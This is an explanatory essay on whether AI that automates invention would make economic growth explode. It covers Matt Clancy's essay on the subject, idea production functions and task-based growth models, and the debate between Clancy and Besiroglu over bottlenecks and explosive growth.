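# Matt Clancy on Automating Invention: Would AI Research Make Economic Growth Explode?

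## Clancy's question: invention by people and invention by machines

Economic growth theory studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Most modern versions trace the rise to new ideas. A better seed or chip design lets the same workers and machines produce more, and one firm's use of the idea leaves it just as available to everyone else. Economists track the result as total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs (labour, machinery, land, energy). So far people have done the inventing, with machines as their tools. If artificial intelligence (AI) did it instead, a richer economy could build more inventors, and those inventors would make the economy richer still. Economists disagree about whether that loop would make growth accelerate without limit, and much of the disagreement is about the values of a few numbers in fairly simple models.

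The economist Matt Clancy explained those models to general readers in *What if we could automate invention?*, an essay in his publication *New Things Under the Sun*. The publication is a "living literature review", a set of articles on the economics of innovation that Clancy revises as new studies come out. Its podcast released a reading of the essay's first draft on 6 September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT's release. Clancy joined Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, in November 2022 and took over its Abundance and Growth Fund in March 2025.

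The essay starts from two opposing trends. Research seems to be getting harder and population growth is slowing, so economic growth might fade out over the next century or two. But AI is advancing quickly, and if machines could do everything that inventors and scientists do, growth might explode instead. Clancy wanted to know whether an outcome between these two is possible. He used a model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) and explained it without mathematics. The later arguments depend on one of its equations, so this section includes it.

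### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas or technology from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. The simplest useful version is

dA/dt = S × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, and S is research effort, which one can think of as the number of inventors. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further discovery. If φ is 0, an inventor adds the same absolute amount each year however much people already know. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative, perhaps because the easy ones have already been made.

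Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, S / A^(1−φ), which is what people usually care about. If φ equals 1, the denominator stays at 1, and a fixed number of inventors can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage forever. Many growth models assume this. If φ is below 1, the denominator grows along with technology, and the same inventors produce an ever smaller percentage gain. To hold growth steady, S has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ). The long-run growth rate of technology is then the growth rate of research effort divided by (1−φ).

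There is a good deal of evidence that φ is below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced in chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. In their best-known case, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research effort in the United States as a whole had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity had slipped. Growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. The finding that the same rate of technological progress needs ever more research effort is usually called "ideas getting harder to find".

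Clancy reviewed this evidence in an earlier article, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. He included "mostly" because steady research on cotton and wheat produced steady gains in yield for long stretches, and before 1990 some areas of medicine did as well or better. He also considered the objection that researchers may now be pursuing other goals, such as drought resistance instead of higher yields. For corn, research effort rose between six- and twentyfold, but yields grew no faster. For a change in goals to explain this, the share of research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95%, and Clancy doesn't believe it did. Another of his examples comes from AI. In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu, who later argued against Clancy in a debate about explosive growth, found that research effort in computer vision had risen about tenfold with no visible speedup in progress.

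### Two ways up the staircase

Clancy replaces the equation with a staircase based on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can harness. A Type 1 civilisation uses all the starlight that reaches its planet, a Type 2 all the energy its star gives off, and a Type 3 all the energy of its galaxy. Each type uses roughly ten billion times as much energy as the one before. Clancy divides each gap into ten steps, so each step means ten times more energy. Humanity is at about 0.7 on the scale.

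He then assumes that everybody in the world is a full-time inventor, that population grows by 0.7% a year and so doubles every century, and that each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. He calls these assumptions simple and unrealistic.

With human inventors, each step is twice as hard as the one before, but the number of people working on it doubles every century, so civilisation climbs one step a century indefinitely. Growth stays steady only because the population keeps growing. If population grew at 1.4% a year, civilisation would climb two steps a century. If population stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the one before, so progress would keep slowing without ever quite stopping. This slowdown is the pessimistic half of Clancy's puzzle.

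Clancy then supposes that robots do the inventing while the humans relax. People build robots out of what the economy produces, so the number of robots depends on how much energy the civilisation commands, while the number of children people have does not depend much on it. Clancy assumes that the number of robots rises tenfold with each step, just as energy does.

| Step | Inventor-years needed (first step = 1) | Robots at work (first step = 1) | Years taken |
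|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

Each step takes a fifth of the time of the previous one. The remaining twenty steps, from a planet's worth of energy to a galaxy's worth, take less than three months in total. Even if the steps never end, their times (100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 and so on) add up to only 125 years. On paper, energy use becomes infinite 25 years after the civilisation reaches 0.7. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. In their milder Type I, growth rates rise without bound but output is finite at every date.

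Clancy concludes from the exercise that growth accelerates if the supply of inventors grows faster than the difficulty of inventing. Here, each step multiplies the number of robots by ten but only doubles the difficulty, so growth accelerates. If each step quadrupled the number of robots instead, growth would still accelerate, with each step taking half as long as the last. If each step less than doubled the number, growth would slow down even with robots doing the inventing. Clancy does not expect anyone to fill a galaxy in three months, since nothing travels faster than light.

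### Does the condition hold?

The essay's tenfold and twofold figures are illustrative, so they are worth comparing with estimated values. In the equation, a tenfold rise in A multiplies the inventor-years per step by 10^(1−φ). Clancy sets that multiple at 2, so 1−φ is the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.3, and his φ is about 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a φ of −2, which they take from Bloom and colleagues. At −2, the research needed for a given percentage gain rises with the cube of technology, so it goes up eightfold whenever technology doubles. This fits the American record fairly well. It would produce the 41-fold fall in growth per researcher if productivity had risen about 3.4 times since the 1930s, or a bit under 2% a year. With a φ of 0.7, productivity would have had to rise more than 200,000 times to produce the same fall.

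This isn't quite fair to Clancy, because φ depends on what A measures, and his A measures energy use while theirs does not. Suppose that ten times more energy went along with only 26% more productivity. Difficulty would then double with each step even at a φ of −2, since 1.26 cubed is 2. So the doubling may be reasonable, but it seems doubtful that an economy only 26% more productive could build ten times as many robots. The important comparison is between the growth in robots and the growth in difficulty over the same stretch of progress, and it doesn't depend on the choice of units.

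How fast the robots multiply depends on who makes the goods. Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which machines do all the research while people still do all the production. Output is then technology times the workforce (A × L), and the economy sets aside part of that output to build capital, here meaning the research machines. With a constant workforce, the stock of machines grows roughly in line with technology. Putting A in place of S in the idea production function gives

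dA/dt ∝ A^(1+φ)

so the growth rate is proportional to A^φ. If φ is above 0, growth feeds on itself and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. At exactly 0 the growth rate is constant, and below 0 it falls as technology advances. With a φ of −2, each doubling of productivity doubles the number of robots but makes the next doubling eight times as much work, so it takes four times as long. If the first doubling took a century, the next would take 400 years and the one after that 1,600. This is Clancy's staircase with the acceleration thrown into reverse, and yet not one human is doing any research.

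The picture changes again if machines also produce the goods, including more machines. Output becomes technology times capital (A × K), and a constant share s of it goes into new capital. Ignoring wear and tear, the two equations are

dK/dt = s × A × K

dA/dt = K × A^φ

Dividing the first by the second gives dK/dA = s × A^(1−φ). So as technology advances, capital approaches s × A^(2−φ) / (2−φ). Putting that back into the second equation leaves

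dA/dt ≈ s/(2−φ) × A²

The exponent no longer contains φ. It remains in the fraction in front, where a lower value delays the explosion, but technology still becomes infinite in finite time whether φ is 0.7 or −2. This happens because machines that build machines multiply faster and faster as technology improves, and their growth eventually outpaces any fixed rate at which ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti model the automation of both goods and ideas, and in the version where machines end up doing every task, incomes become infinite in finite time even with φ at −2.

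Clancy lists the lack of a goods-producing sector among the simplifications that don't matter much, but for his robot inventors this is true only if φ is above 0. With the estimate of φ that Jones and Tonetti use, the omission matters more than anything else in the example, because growth would still slow down if robots only invented, but would explode if they also built robots.

### The fishermen and the pond

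All of this assumes that φ would stay the same whoever did the research, but it may not. Economists have proposed two main reasons why ideas get harder to find, and AI would affect each differently.

One is fishing out. Inventors find the easy ideas first, and the ones left are harder to find. The other is the burden of knowledge, an argument that Benjamin Jones made in 2009. Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what is already known, and there is more to learn every year. As evidence, Jones pointed out that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams were getting larger.

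Aghion and colleagues think that AI might escape the burden of knowledge, because the burden comes from the limit on how much one human can learn, and a machine could take in far more of what is known. Fishing out looks harder to escape. AI may be a better fisherman, they write, but it "would not change what is in the pond". They add that the same limit could apply to AI research. If better designs for AI systems also get harder to find, an AI improving itself will run into diminishing returns, and its capability need not rise rapidly.

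The −2 comes from a century of human research, so it presumably mixes both effects. If machines are free of one of them, their φ is higher than −2, but we can't tell from data on human researchers how much higher. The work needed for each further doubling of technology now rises eightfold. For growth to explode when machines only do research, it would have to rise less than twofold. That is possible if the burden of knowledge accounts for most of the historical decline. The ages of inventors and the sizes of their teams show that the burden exists, but not how much of the decline it explains.

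## Clancy's case: machines that do almost everything still leave growth steady

In both of Clancy's opening cases, one kind of inventor does all the inventing. Actual automation has been piecemeal. Word processors took over typesetting, statistical software took over the arithmetic, search engines replaced searching the library stacks, and people kept doing the rest. The main part of the essay is about what happens to growth while machines do some of the inventing and keep taking over more.

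### The class project

Clancy follows Aghion and colleagues in treating invention as a very large number of separate tasks, from reading the literature to running experiments to finding customers, all of which must be done. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* reduces research to two tasks, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarises the papers instantly, the next paper has to wait for someone to do the pipetting.

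Suppose people start out doing every task, and each year machines take over 2.3% of the tasks people still do. People do 97.7% of the tasks after one year, about 95.5% after two years, and about 10% after a century. The machines' share keeps getting closer to 100% without reaching it.

In this model, growth stays steady even as the economy gets closer to one where robots do all the inventing. Clancy explains why by comparing invention to a class project. Each student has a different part to do, and the teacher won't let anyone leave until all the parts are finished, so everyone has to wait for the slowest student, however fast the others are.

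So the time it takes to climb a step depends only on the tasks that people still do. Each of these takes twice as many inventor-hours as on the previous step. Population growth supplies 0.7% more labour a year, and people moving from automated tasks supply another 2.3%. Labour per remaining task therefore grows by 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years, which is how long civilisation takes to climb each step, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. This pace is steady, and over four times as fast as people manage on their own.

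In the model, automation could also prevent the slowdown that Clancy worried about at the start. If population stopped growing, labour per remaining task would still grow by 2.3% a year, and a step would take 30 years. Growth could continue even if the number of inventors shrank, so long as it shrank more slowly than machines took over tasks.

### The formula behind the 23 years

Aghion and colleagues reach the same result with a more general idea production function. It replaces the single quantity of research effort with a combination of the effort X that goes into each task:

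dA/dt = A^φ × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, as in Clancy's class project, only the task with the least effort counts. When σ is between 0 and 1, ρ is negative and every task is still essential, but a surplus in one can partly cover a shortage in another.

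Now let machines do a share β (beta) of the tasks. Spread K machines evenly over those and S researchers evenly over the others, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^φ × [(B × K)^ρ + (C × S)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where B = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) and C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ). C measures how much more each researcher contributes because machines have taken over other tasks. With ρ negative, the smaller of the two terms B × K and C × S ends up setting the pace. If machines are plentiful, that is C × S, the human part. Long-run growth in technology is then

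g = (g_C + n) / (1−φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_C is the growth rate of C. If machines take over a constant fraction θ (theta) of the remaining tasks each year, g_C = −((1−ρ)/ρ) × θ. Substituting for ρ turns this into θ/(1−σ), which is easier to read. In the strictest case, with σ at 0, g_C is just θ. With σ at 0.5 it is twice θ, because the shortage of human effort does less damage as it comes to affect fewer tasks.

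The table applies this to Clancy's numbers, with θ at 2.3% and n at 0.7%.

| Elasticity σ | Growth of effective research labour (g_C + n) | Years per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 13 |
| 0.75 | 9.9% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 23.7% | 3 |

Growth is steady in every row, but steady growth can be very fast. The steady rate rises without limit as the elasticity σ approaches 1, so even if tasks are essential, we can't say much about how fast growth will be without knowing how far σ is below 1. The rate also depends on φ. Jones and Tonetti use an estimate of −2, which makes 1−φ equal to 3, so 3% growth in effective research labour gives 1% growth in technology. For technology to grow 20% a year, effective research labour would have to grow 60% a year.

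The formula holds only if machines stay plentiful. As long as people make the goods, the stock of machines grows only about as fast as output, which is sure to be fast enough if φ is above 0. With φ at −2 and Clancy's other numbers, the stock of machines would grow by 1.7% a year while effective human labour grew by 3%, and the machines' own tasks would eventually become the bottleneck. This probably doesn't matter much for computing, which has become cheaper far faster than output has grown, but it might matter for laboratory robots.

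### The rate and the level

Clancy takes two lessons from the model. The first is that growth depends on how fast machines take over tasks, not on the share they already do. He thinks this fits the computer age, when researchers handed one task after another to machines while growth stayed steady or slowed. The second is that full automation is the one exception. Growth can accelerate once machines do every task, because slow human labour no longer holds up any of the work, but it doesn't accelerate at all when machines do 99% of tasks.

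Clancy accepts, however, that a sudden jump in automation would bring a jump in growth. The formula gives an idea of how long that would last. Suppose technology is growing by 2% a year, φ is −2, σ is 0, and machines take over 90% of research tasks overnight. With ten times as many people on each remaining task, growth jumps to 20%. But every 26% rise in technology doubles the difficulty of the next gain. If automation then stops and research labour keeps growing as before, growth falls to 10% after about two years and 4% after ten. Technology ends up a little more than twice as high as it would otherwise have been. If σ is 0.5, growth jumps to 200% but still falls below 20% within two years. So machines that do only research, and not all of it, could raise growth dramatically for a few years, but not for a whole decade.

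### If the tasks are not essential

Clancy calls the essential-task assumption probably the most critical one in the essay. To show how it could fail, he describes a science in which robots analyse data and only people can run experiments. If researchers could make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, growth would accelerate much as it does under full automation. Clancy thinks human tasks are an important bottleneck for a large subset of innovation.

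Aghion and colleagues work out what happens at higher elasticities. With σ at exactly 1, a one-time increase in automation permanently raises the growth rate, and growth can explode before machines do everything. Under their condition, if φ is −2 and machines do the same share of research tasks as of production tasks, growth explodes when that share is above three quarters. With σ above 1, researchers are no longer necessary, and accumulating capital can make growth explode even if automation never advances. Since nothing like that has happened, they treat a σ below 1 as the natural case.

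Computing provides a more direct test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Clancy considered applying enormous amounts of digital labour to the tasks that AI can do. He thinks the world has more or less run that experiment already. Aghion and colleagues compare Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, which performed about 500,000 operations a second, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which performed about 90 quadrillion, more than 100 billion times as many. Economic growth did not speed up over that period, as it surely would have if arithmetic were a good substitute for the other parts of research and production.

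This is good evidence about arithmetic but weaker evidence about AI, since a system that reads papers and designs experiments does things much closer to what people still do. Substitution may also look poor partly because computers could perform only a small share of all tasks.

### A billion little bottlenecks

Machines might instead quickly take over most or all of the remaining tasks. Clancy's case against this comes mainly from his 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of the research group Epoch. In *The Great Inflection?*, they defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least ten years. They also assumed that AI could do most or all of what people do, including running companies and designing experiments. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI's spread through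 the economy.

Some of these are physical. Most jobs involve doing something in the physical world, and good enough robots may be slow to arrive. Some industries may run short of a raw material. Data can be scarce too, because much of what workers know has never been written down. A robot might have to learn such a job at the pace of a human apprentice, because the work produces data only that fast.

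Other bottlenecks are physical processes that take time, and a faster mind shortens only the thinking between them. Crops take a season to grow. Researchers testing a drug have to wait for the disease to progress, and engineers testing a rocket have to build and launch it, and sometimes see it explode, before they can improve the design.

Rules and preferences could also limit how much AI speeds up growth. New drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and lawyers, doctors, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Clancy expects governments to update these rules eventually, but through slow democratic politics. People also pay for human company. They go to concerts although they could stream the same songs at home, and they may insist that humans make the final decisions in courts and governments. Finally, much intelligence goes into zero-sum contests. If rival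 advertisers, political parties or patent lawyers all get better AI, their efforts may largely cancel out.

Clancy argues that these obstacles add up, with materials holding back one sector, data another and regulation a third, though he doesn't think any one of them would prevent explosive growth alone. Some sectors may have no serious obstacle and see explosive progress, but their products then become cheap and, unless people want vastly more of them, shrink to a small share of GDP. William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines end up making nearly all goods, yet people still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few things that only people can do stay expensive.

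The items on the list limit growth in different ways, though. Slow drug trials hold back invention itself, so they belong in the idea production function. A taste for live music instead limits how much of the abundance from invention shows up as GDP growth. Regulation might only delay the acceleration, in which case the list bears more on when growth explodes than on whether it does. Clancy replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that a long delay would change the outcome. If full automation takes many decades, it will arrive in a rich society that spends much of its income on things machines can't provide. Cheaper machine-made goods would then add little to growth.

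### A century of automation, and countries 50 years behind

Besiroglu argued in the debate that bottlenecks attract investment, so an economy with a huge supply of digital workers would use them to automate whatever was holding it back. Clancy doubts this because of the historical record. Machines now unload ships, as dockworkers used to, and silicon chips do the sums that rooms full of human "computers" once did. In principle, firms could have built as many of these machines as they liked. The workers whom machines replaced moved to other jobs, rising wages made further automation more profitable, and spending on research rose. Yet growth in American income per person stayed at about 2% a year for more than a century. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, but their effects are hard to find on a chart of growth.

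Steady growth over that century fits the model well, but it can't show that the pattern will continue, because human ingenuity limited throughout the period how fast machines took over tasks, and AI might remove that limit. The record is better evidence against the claim that incentives alone will quickly clear the remaining bottlenecks.

Defenders of explosive growth cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because growth then rose roughly tenfold. Clancy checked economist Angus Maddison's long-run data and found that the break was less clean. Between about 1200 and 1600, growth reached industrial-era rates about a third of the time, and fairly often averaged that much for 30 years or so before setbacks wiped out the gains. After industrialisation, fast growth lasted. Clancy argues that modern economies don't regularly reach 20% growth and then fall back, so sustained growth at that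 rate would be a bigger departure from the past than the Industrial Revolution was.

His most original argument in the 80,000 Hours interview is about poor countries. If 100 billion digital scientists handed over blueprints for everything people would otherwise invent in the next 50 years, the world would be in roughly the position of many countries today, which use technology 50 years behind that of the United States. In some ways these countries have it even easier, because they can buy advanced chips without building the factories that make them, and they can borrow abroad to pay for the investment. Yet most of them don't catch up quickly. Even the best performers, such as the fast-growing Asian economies, grew about 10% a year, with perhaps a single year at 15%. The countries that have grown by 20% were almost always small and had discovered natural resources.

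Clancy points out that early growth theorists made a similar mistake. Their models implied that investment would pour into countries with little capital and that these countries would catch up fast. A sceptic who brought up local frictions might have been told that the gap in capital was far too large for them to matter, but in most countries frictions prevented this rapid catch-up.

The comparison isn't exact. Fifty years of growth at 2% a year makes only a 2.7-fold difference in income, so a country that far behind could catch up in ten years by growing at a little under 13% a year. It would run out of technology to copy before it had grown by 20% a year for a decade. But plenty of countries that started much further behind didn't reach 20% either. A more serious difference is that a poor country can't multiply its skilled workers and managers at will, which AI is supposed to make possible.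 The argument works best against the idea that having the knowledge is enough for growth that fast.

### Limits that full automation would not remove

Some bottlenecks might remain even if machines did every task. Aghion and colleagues allow productivity to grow at different speeds in different tasks. Computing speed, for example, has improved more than 100-billionfold, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much useful work any engine can get out of heat. If a superintelligence made productivity infinite in some tasks but could not improve it in the rest, output would depend on the rest. As long as those tasks were essential, output could not become infinite in finite time.

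The speed of light is a simple example of this. However fast the robots on Clancy's staircase invent, they still have to cross the galaxy, which he reckons takes about a million years. The Milky Way is closer to 100,000 light-years across, so his estimate is roughly ten times too high, but even at the speed of light the crossing would take about 100,000 years.

Natural laws are a stronger argument against infinite growth than against ten years of 20% growth. A limit on the efficiency of power plants, for example, doesn't stop machines from building more plants. Aghion and colleagues say that growth could still accelerate if machines could do all the remaining tasks cheaply and those tasks improved at least somewhat. How soon such limits would constrain growth depends on how close the economy already is to them, which the model doesn't specify.

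### What Clancy expects

In the essay, which he first drafted in 2022, Clancy wrote that working through the model had made him more confident, though not certain, that growth would not start accelerating continuously in his lifetime. He suspected that the last few percent of tasks would be more important and harder than people expected, so full automation would seem "perpetually around the corner".

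In the 2023 debate, Clancy thought that AI able to do most or all human tasks would have a 10% to 20% chance of causing explosive growth, depending on his mood, with most of that probability near the low end of what counts as explosive. Besiroglu said 65%. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy said he expected somewhat faster growth but found 20% a year "pretty unlikely", partly because he generally distrusts models outside the conditions they were built for. A simplification that does no harm at 2% growth might be decisive at 20%.

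In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he repeated his estimate of 10% to 20% and said that even 5% growth a year would strike him as crazy. He said he would take explosive growth more seriously if many sectors rapidly adopted AI at once, or if research teams shrank, which would suggest that scientists were handing their co-authors' work to machines. Language models had already unsettled him a little, and he was glad that writing literature reviews was no longer his full-time job.

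The probability dates from 2023 and 2024, but Clancy was still a sceptic in August 2026. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 5%. After months in which both groups had incentives to understand each other, the experts were still at 25% and the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5%. In a follow-up study, 22 participants each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts still didn't converge.

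Clancy thinks this happened because the arguments on both sides are weak. Economic models produce explosive growth under some assumptions and normal growth under others. He argues that when evidence is that weak, people are right to stay close to their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience mostly unrelated to AI.

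## The case that growth explodes despite bottlenecks

Tamay Besiroglu starts from the same family of growth models as Clancy but reaches a different conclusion. In their 2023 debate, he put the probability of explosive growth at 65% if AI does the vast majority of the tasks that people do now. He also thought AI with the full range of human abilities was about 80% likely to arrive this century. Multiplying the two gives 52%, so he considered explosive growth slightly more likely than not.

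### Workers that money can copy

An economy that doubles its workers and capital can run a second copy of every farm and factory, which alone would double output. But twice as many people also come up with more ideas, and everyone can use those ideas at once, so output more than doubles. For most of history, a richer economy could feed more people, who then had more ideas. Besiroglu follows the economist Michael Kremer in thinking that this loop made growth speed up over thousands of years.

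In the modern economy, extra output no longer brings extra people, and biology limits population growth to a few percent a year. Besiroglu thinks this is why growth has stayed near 2%. Electricity, chemistry and computers made workers more productive without adding to their number. An AI that can replace a worker does add to it, because the AI runs on a chip and anyone with money can run more copies. Extra output would again pay for more workers, who would come up with ideas.

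Clancy agrees that the models imply this, which is one reason he doesn't call explosive growth impossible. But he argues that the loop closes only if AI can do every essential task. He also points out that nobody credits the earlier accelerations, or East Asia's years of double-digit growth, to a sudden influx of intelligence.

### What three quarters of the tasks would buy

Besiroglu doesn't think AI has to automate every task for growth to explode. He reckons that if AI could do 75% of all tasks, having ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling all human labour. His figure is about right for an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one third, if people stay in their old jobs. At 0.5, three times as many digital workers would be enough. At 0, adding digital workers wouldn't raise output until people moved to other work.

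Suppose AI makes 75% of tasks so cheap that they no longer limit output, and everyone who used to do them retrains for the other 25%. Each remaining task then has four times as many workers. If σ is 0, output rises fourfold. If σ is 0.5, the abundance of automated work multiplies output by another four, so it rises 16-fold. The growth rate during the transition depends on how long the transition takes.

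| Time taken | Growth per year at σ = 0 | Growth per year at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15% | 32% |
| 30 years | 5% | 10% |
| 100 years | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Much of the dispute depends on how fast automation happens, because the same automation could be the biggest economic event in history or roughly a repeat of the twentieth century. Besiroglu told Clancy that ruling out explosive growth would require showing that automation will take about a century. The table supports a weaker claim than his, since even 30 years is too slow for growth of 20% a year. Besiroglu expected output to rise between 10- and 100-fold, and only the top of that range, which needs a σ of about 0.7, would give 20% a year for as long as 25 years.

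He himself forecast that the world would have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after it had enough for 20%. Over that period, the number of people per remaining task rises eightfold. Spread over 30 years, this adds 7 percentage points to annual growth at a σ of 0 and 15 at a σ of 0.5. Either increase would be astonishing, but neither quite meets the two men's definition of explosive growth.

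Besiroglu gave two reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier machines. First, each of those machines did a small part of a job, and firms had to reorganise much other work around it, while an AI that can do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once. Second, engineers had to invent each machine, but investors can improve an AI at many tasks together by buying more computing power. He said that the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade and had grown 100-millionfold. (Doubling every six months for ten years actually gives about a millionfold.) Clancy replied that economic growth hadn't accelerated in that decade. This reply is weak because the AI of 2023 could replace few workers, however much computing power had gone into it.

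Even partial automation has a large effect in Clancy's own staircase example. Suppose people do all the inventing and climb one step a century. Machines then take over 90% of the tasks overnight but never automate the rest, so each remaining task gets ten times as much labour. Because each step is twice as hard as the last, the extra labour eventually puts civilisation about 3.3 steps above where it would otherwise have been. Each step multiplies energy use by ten, so civilisation would use about 2,000 times as much energy.

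As Clancy says, growth eventually returns to one step a century. But energy use first rises sixfold in ten years, or almost 20% a year, and after a century civilisation is only two and a half steps ahead, with more of the gain still to come. The staircase favours this scenario because its φ is about 0.7. With a φ of −2, the burst of growth fades within a few years. Still, the essay's main result is only that growth won't accelerate forever, which leaves room for a very large rise.

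### Getting past the remaining tasks

Besiroglu expects investors to target whatever AI can't yet do, though Clancy points out that a century of such incentives hasn't made growth accelerate. Besiroglu also argues that severe bottlenecks would delay the explosion and make it more sudden. While one hard-to-automate task holds back an economy, productivity keeps building up everywhere else, so output jumps when a machine finally does that task. This argument works if the last tasks are automated at roughly the same time. Clancy lists very many such tasks and expects them to be automated slowly, with new problems replacing old ones.

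Besiroglu suggests making up for slow experiments by running more of them at once. For example, a company could launch a hundred different rocket designs together instead of testing one a year. This is wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it. He also imagines a thousand times as much thinking going into research, including the design of better experiments. Simulations might replace other experiments, such as some crash tests or early checks on whether a drug is toxic.

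Running experiments in parallel works when researchers already know which designs are worth trying. It helps less when they need each result to choose the next question, and it can't make a disease progress faster. Clancy called these remedies speculative. He said explosive growth was possible, depending on how the unknowns turned out, but he suspected that most outcomes wouldn't produce it.

Besiroglu said a shortage of a raw material matters only if the economy can't do without the material, advanced technology can't provide a substitute, and even a huge effort can't raise supply roughly tenfold. Clancy had suggested rare earth metals as a possible example. Besiroglu said he lacked the expertise to judge whether they met these conditions, but he considered such arguments weak without evidence. Clancy replied that no single shortage had to be decisive.

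Besiroglu and Clancy came closest to agreeing on regulation. Besiroglu noted that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, training would be 10,000 times cheaper after a decade, so he argued that governments would soon struggle to enforce restrictions. Enormous profits would also give people a reason to change or evade the rules, and workers whose labour had lost its value might have less political power to defend them. Clancy objected that these arguments assume AI has already become as powerful as Besiroglu expects. If other bottlenecks hold it back, the profits and the political pressure will be smaller too. Besiroglu conceded it was hard to be confident either way, and closed the debate by saying any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

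### Explosion at a σ of 1

So far, human tasks have been essential. If σ is exactly 1, they matter less. Doubling the machines then always raises output by the same percentage, however few people do the remaining work. Aghion and colleagues found that growth in this case becomes infinite in finite time if

β / ((1 − α) × (1 − φ)) > 1

where α is the share of goods production that machines do and β is their share of research.

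The expression measures the effect of a small improvement going once around the loop from technology to capital and back. A 1% rise in technology raises output, and some of that output becomes new capital, which produces more output and more capital. In the long run, capital rises by 1/(1−α) percent. Each extra 1% of capital then raises technology by β/(1−φ) percent, because some capital is used for research.

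If φ is −2 and machines do 80% of the work in both production and research, a 1% rise in technology brings 5% more capital, which brings 1.33% more technology. Each round is bigger than the one before, so growth explodes even though people still do a fifth of the work. If machines do only a third of the work in production and half in research, a 1% rise in technology brings 1.5% more capital, which brings just 0.25% more technology, and the effect dies away.

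The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, so the condition still holds. Charles Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) gives a shorter proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced when Jones gave it the problem. This proof replaces K with K^(1−α) and A with A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from both equations and leaves only the strength of the loop.

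The premise that σ equals 1 is harder to believe. If it did, capital owners' share of income would equal the share of tasks that machines do. A century of automation should then have raised both capital's share and the growth rate, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore prefer a σ below 1. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer another explanation, that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over the old ones. If that is right, the record is weaker evidence about σ, but growth could still change once AI also did the new tasks. Besiroglu saw no reason why each wave of automation should keep leaving work for people to do.

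### Automating AI research first

In another version of the argument, AI only needs to be able to do AI research at first. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow AI's use in medicine or law. But he wrote that once AI could do AI research, the automated researchers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues tested this claim in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025).

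If Aschenbrenner is right, Clancy's model leaves out the most important feedback, which is that automated AI researchers would speed up automation itself. In the essay, machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, and growth is steady because that rate never changes. If the rate rose instead, growth would accelerate for as long as it kept rising, even if every task were essential.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the model. The amount of AI labour equals software efficiency times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. This labour does some fraction of the human tasks in four activities: making goods, software research, chip research and all other research. Better software and chips increase AI labour, which improves both further. Higher output also pays for more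 chips.

The condition for explosive growth is a weighted sum. With the estimates in the 2025 version, it is roughly

f(goods) + f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) + 0.5 × f(other research) > 1

where each f is the fraction of that activity's human tasks that AI has taken over. The weights differ mainly because ideas get harder to find at different speeds. For the economy as a whole, 1% more research effort yields about 0.3% more technology, which is equivalent to a φ of about −2. In software it yields about 1%, with estimates from 0.8 to 1.3, and in chips about 5%.

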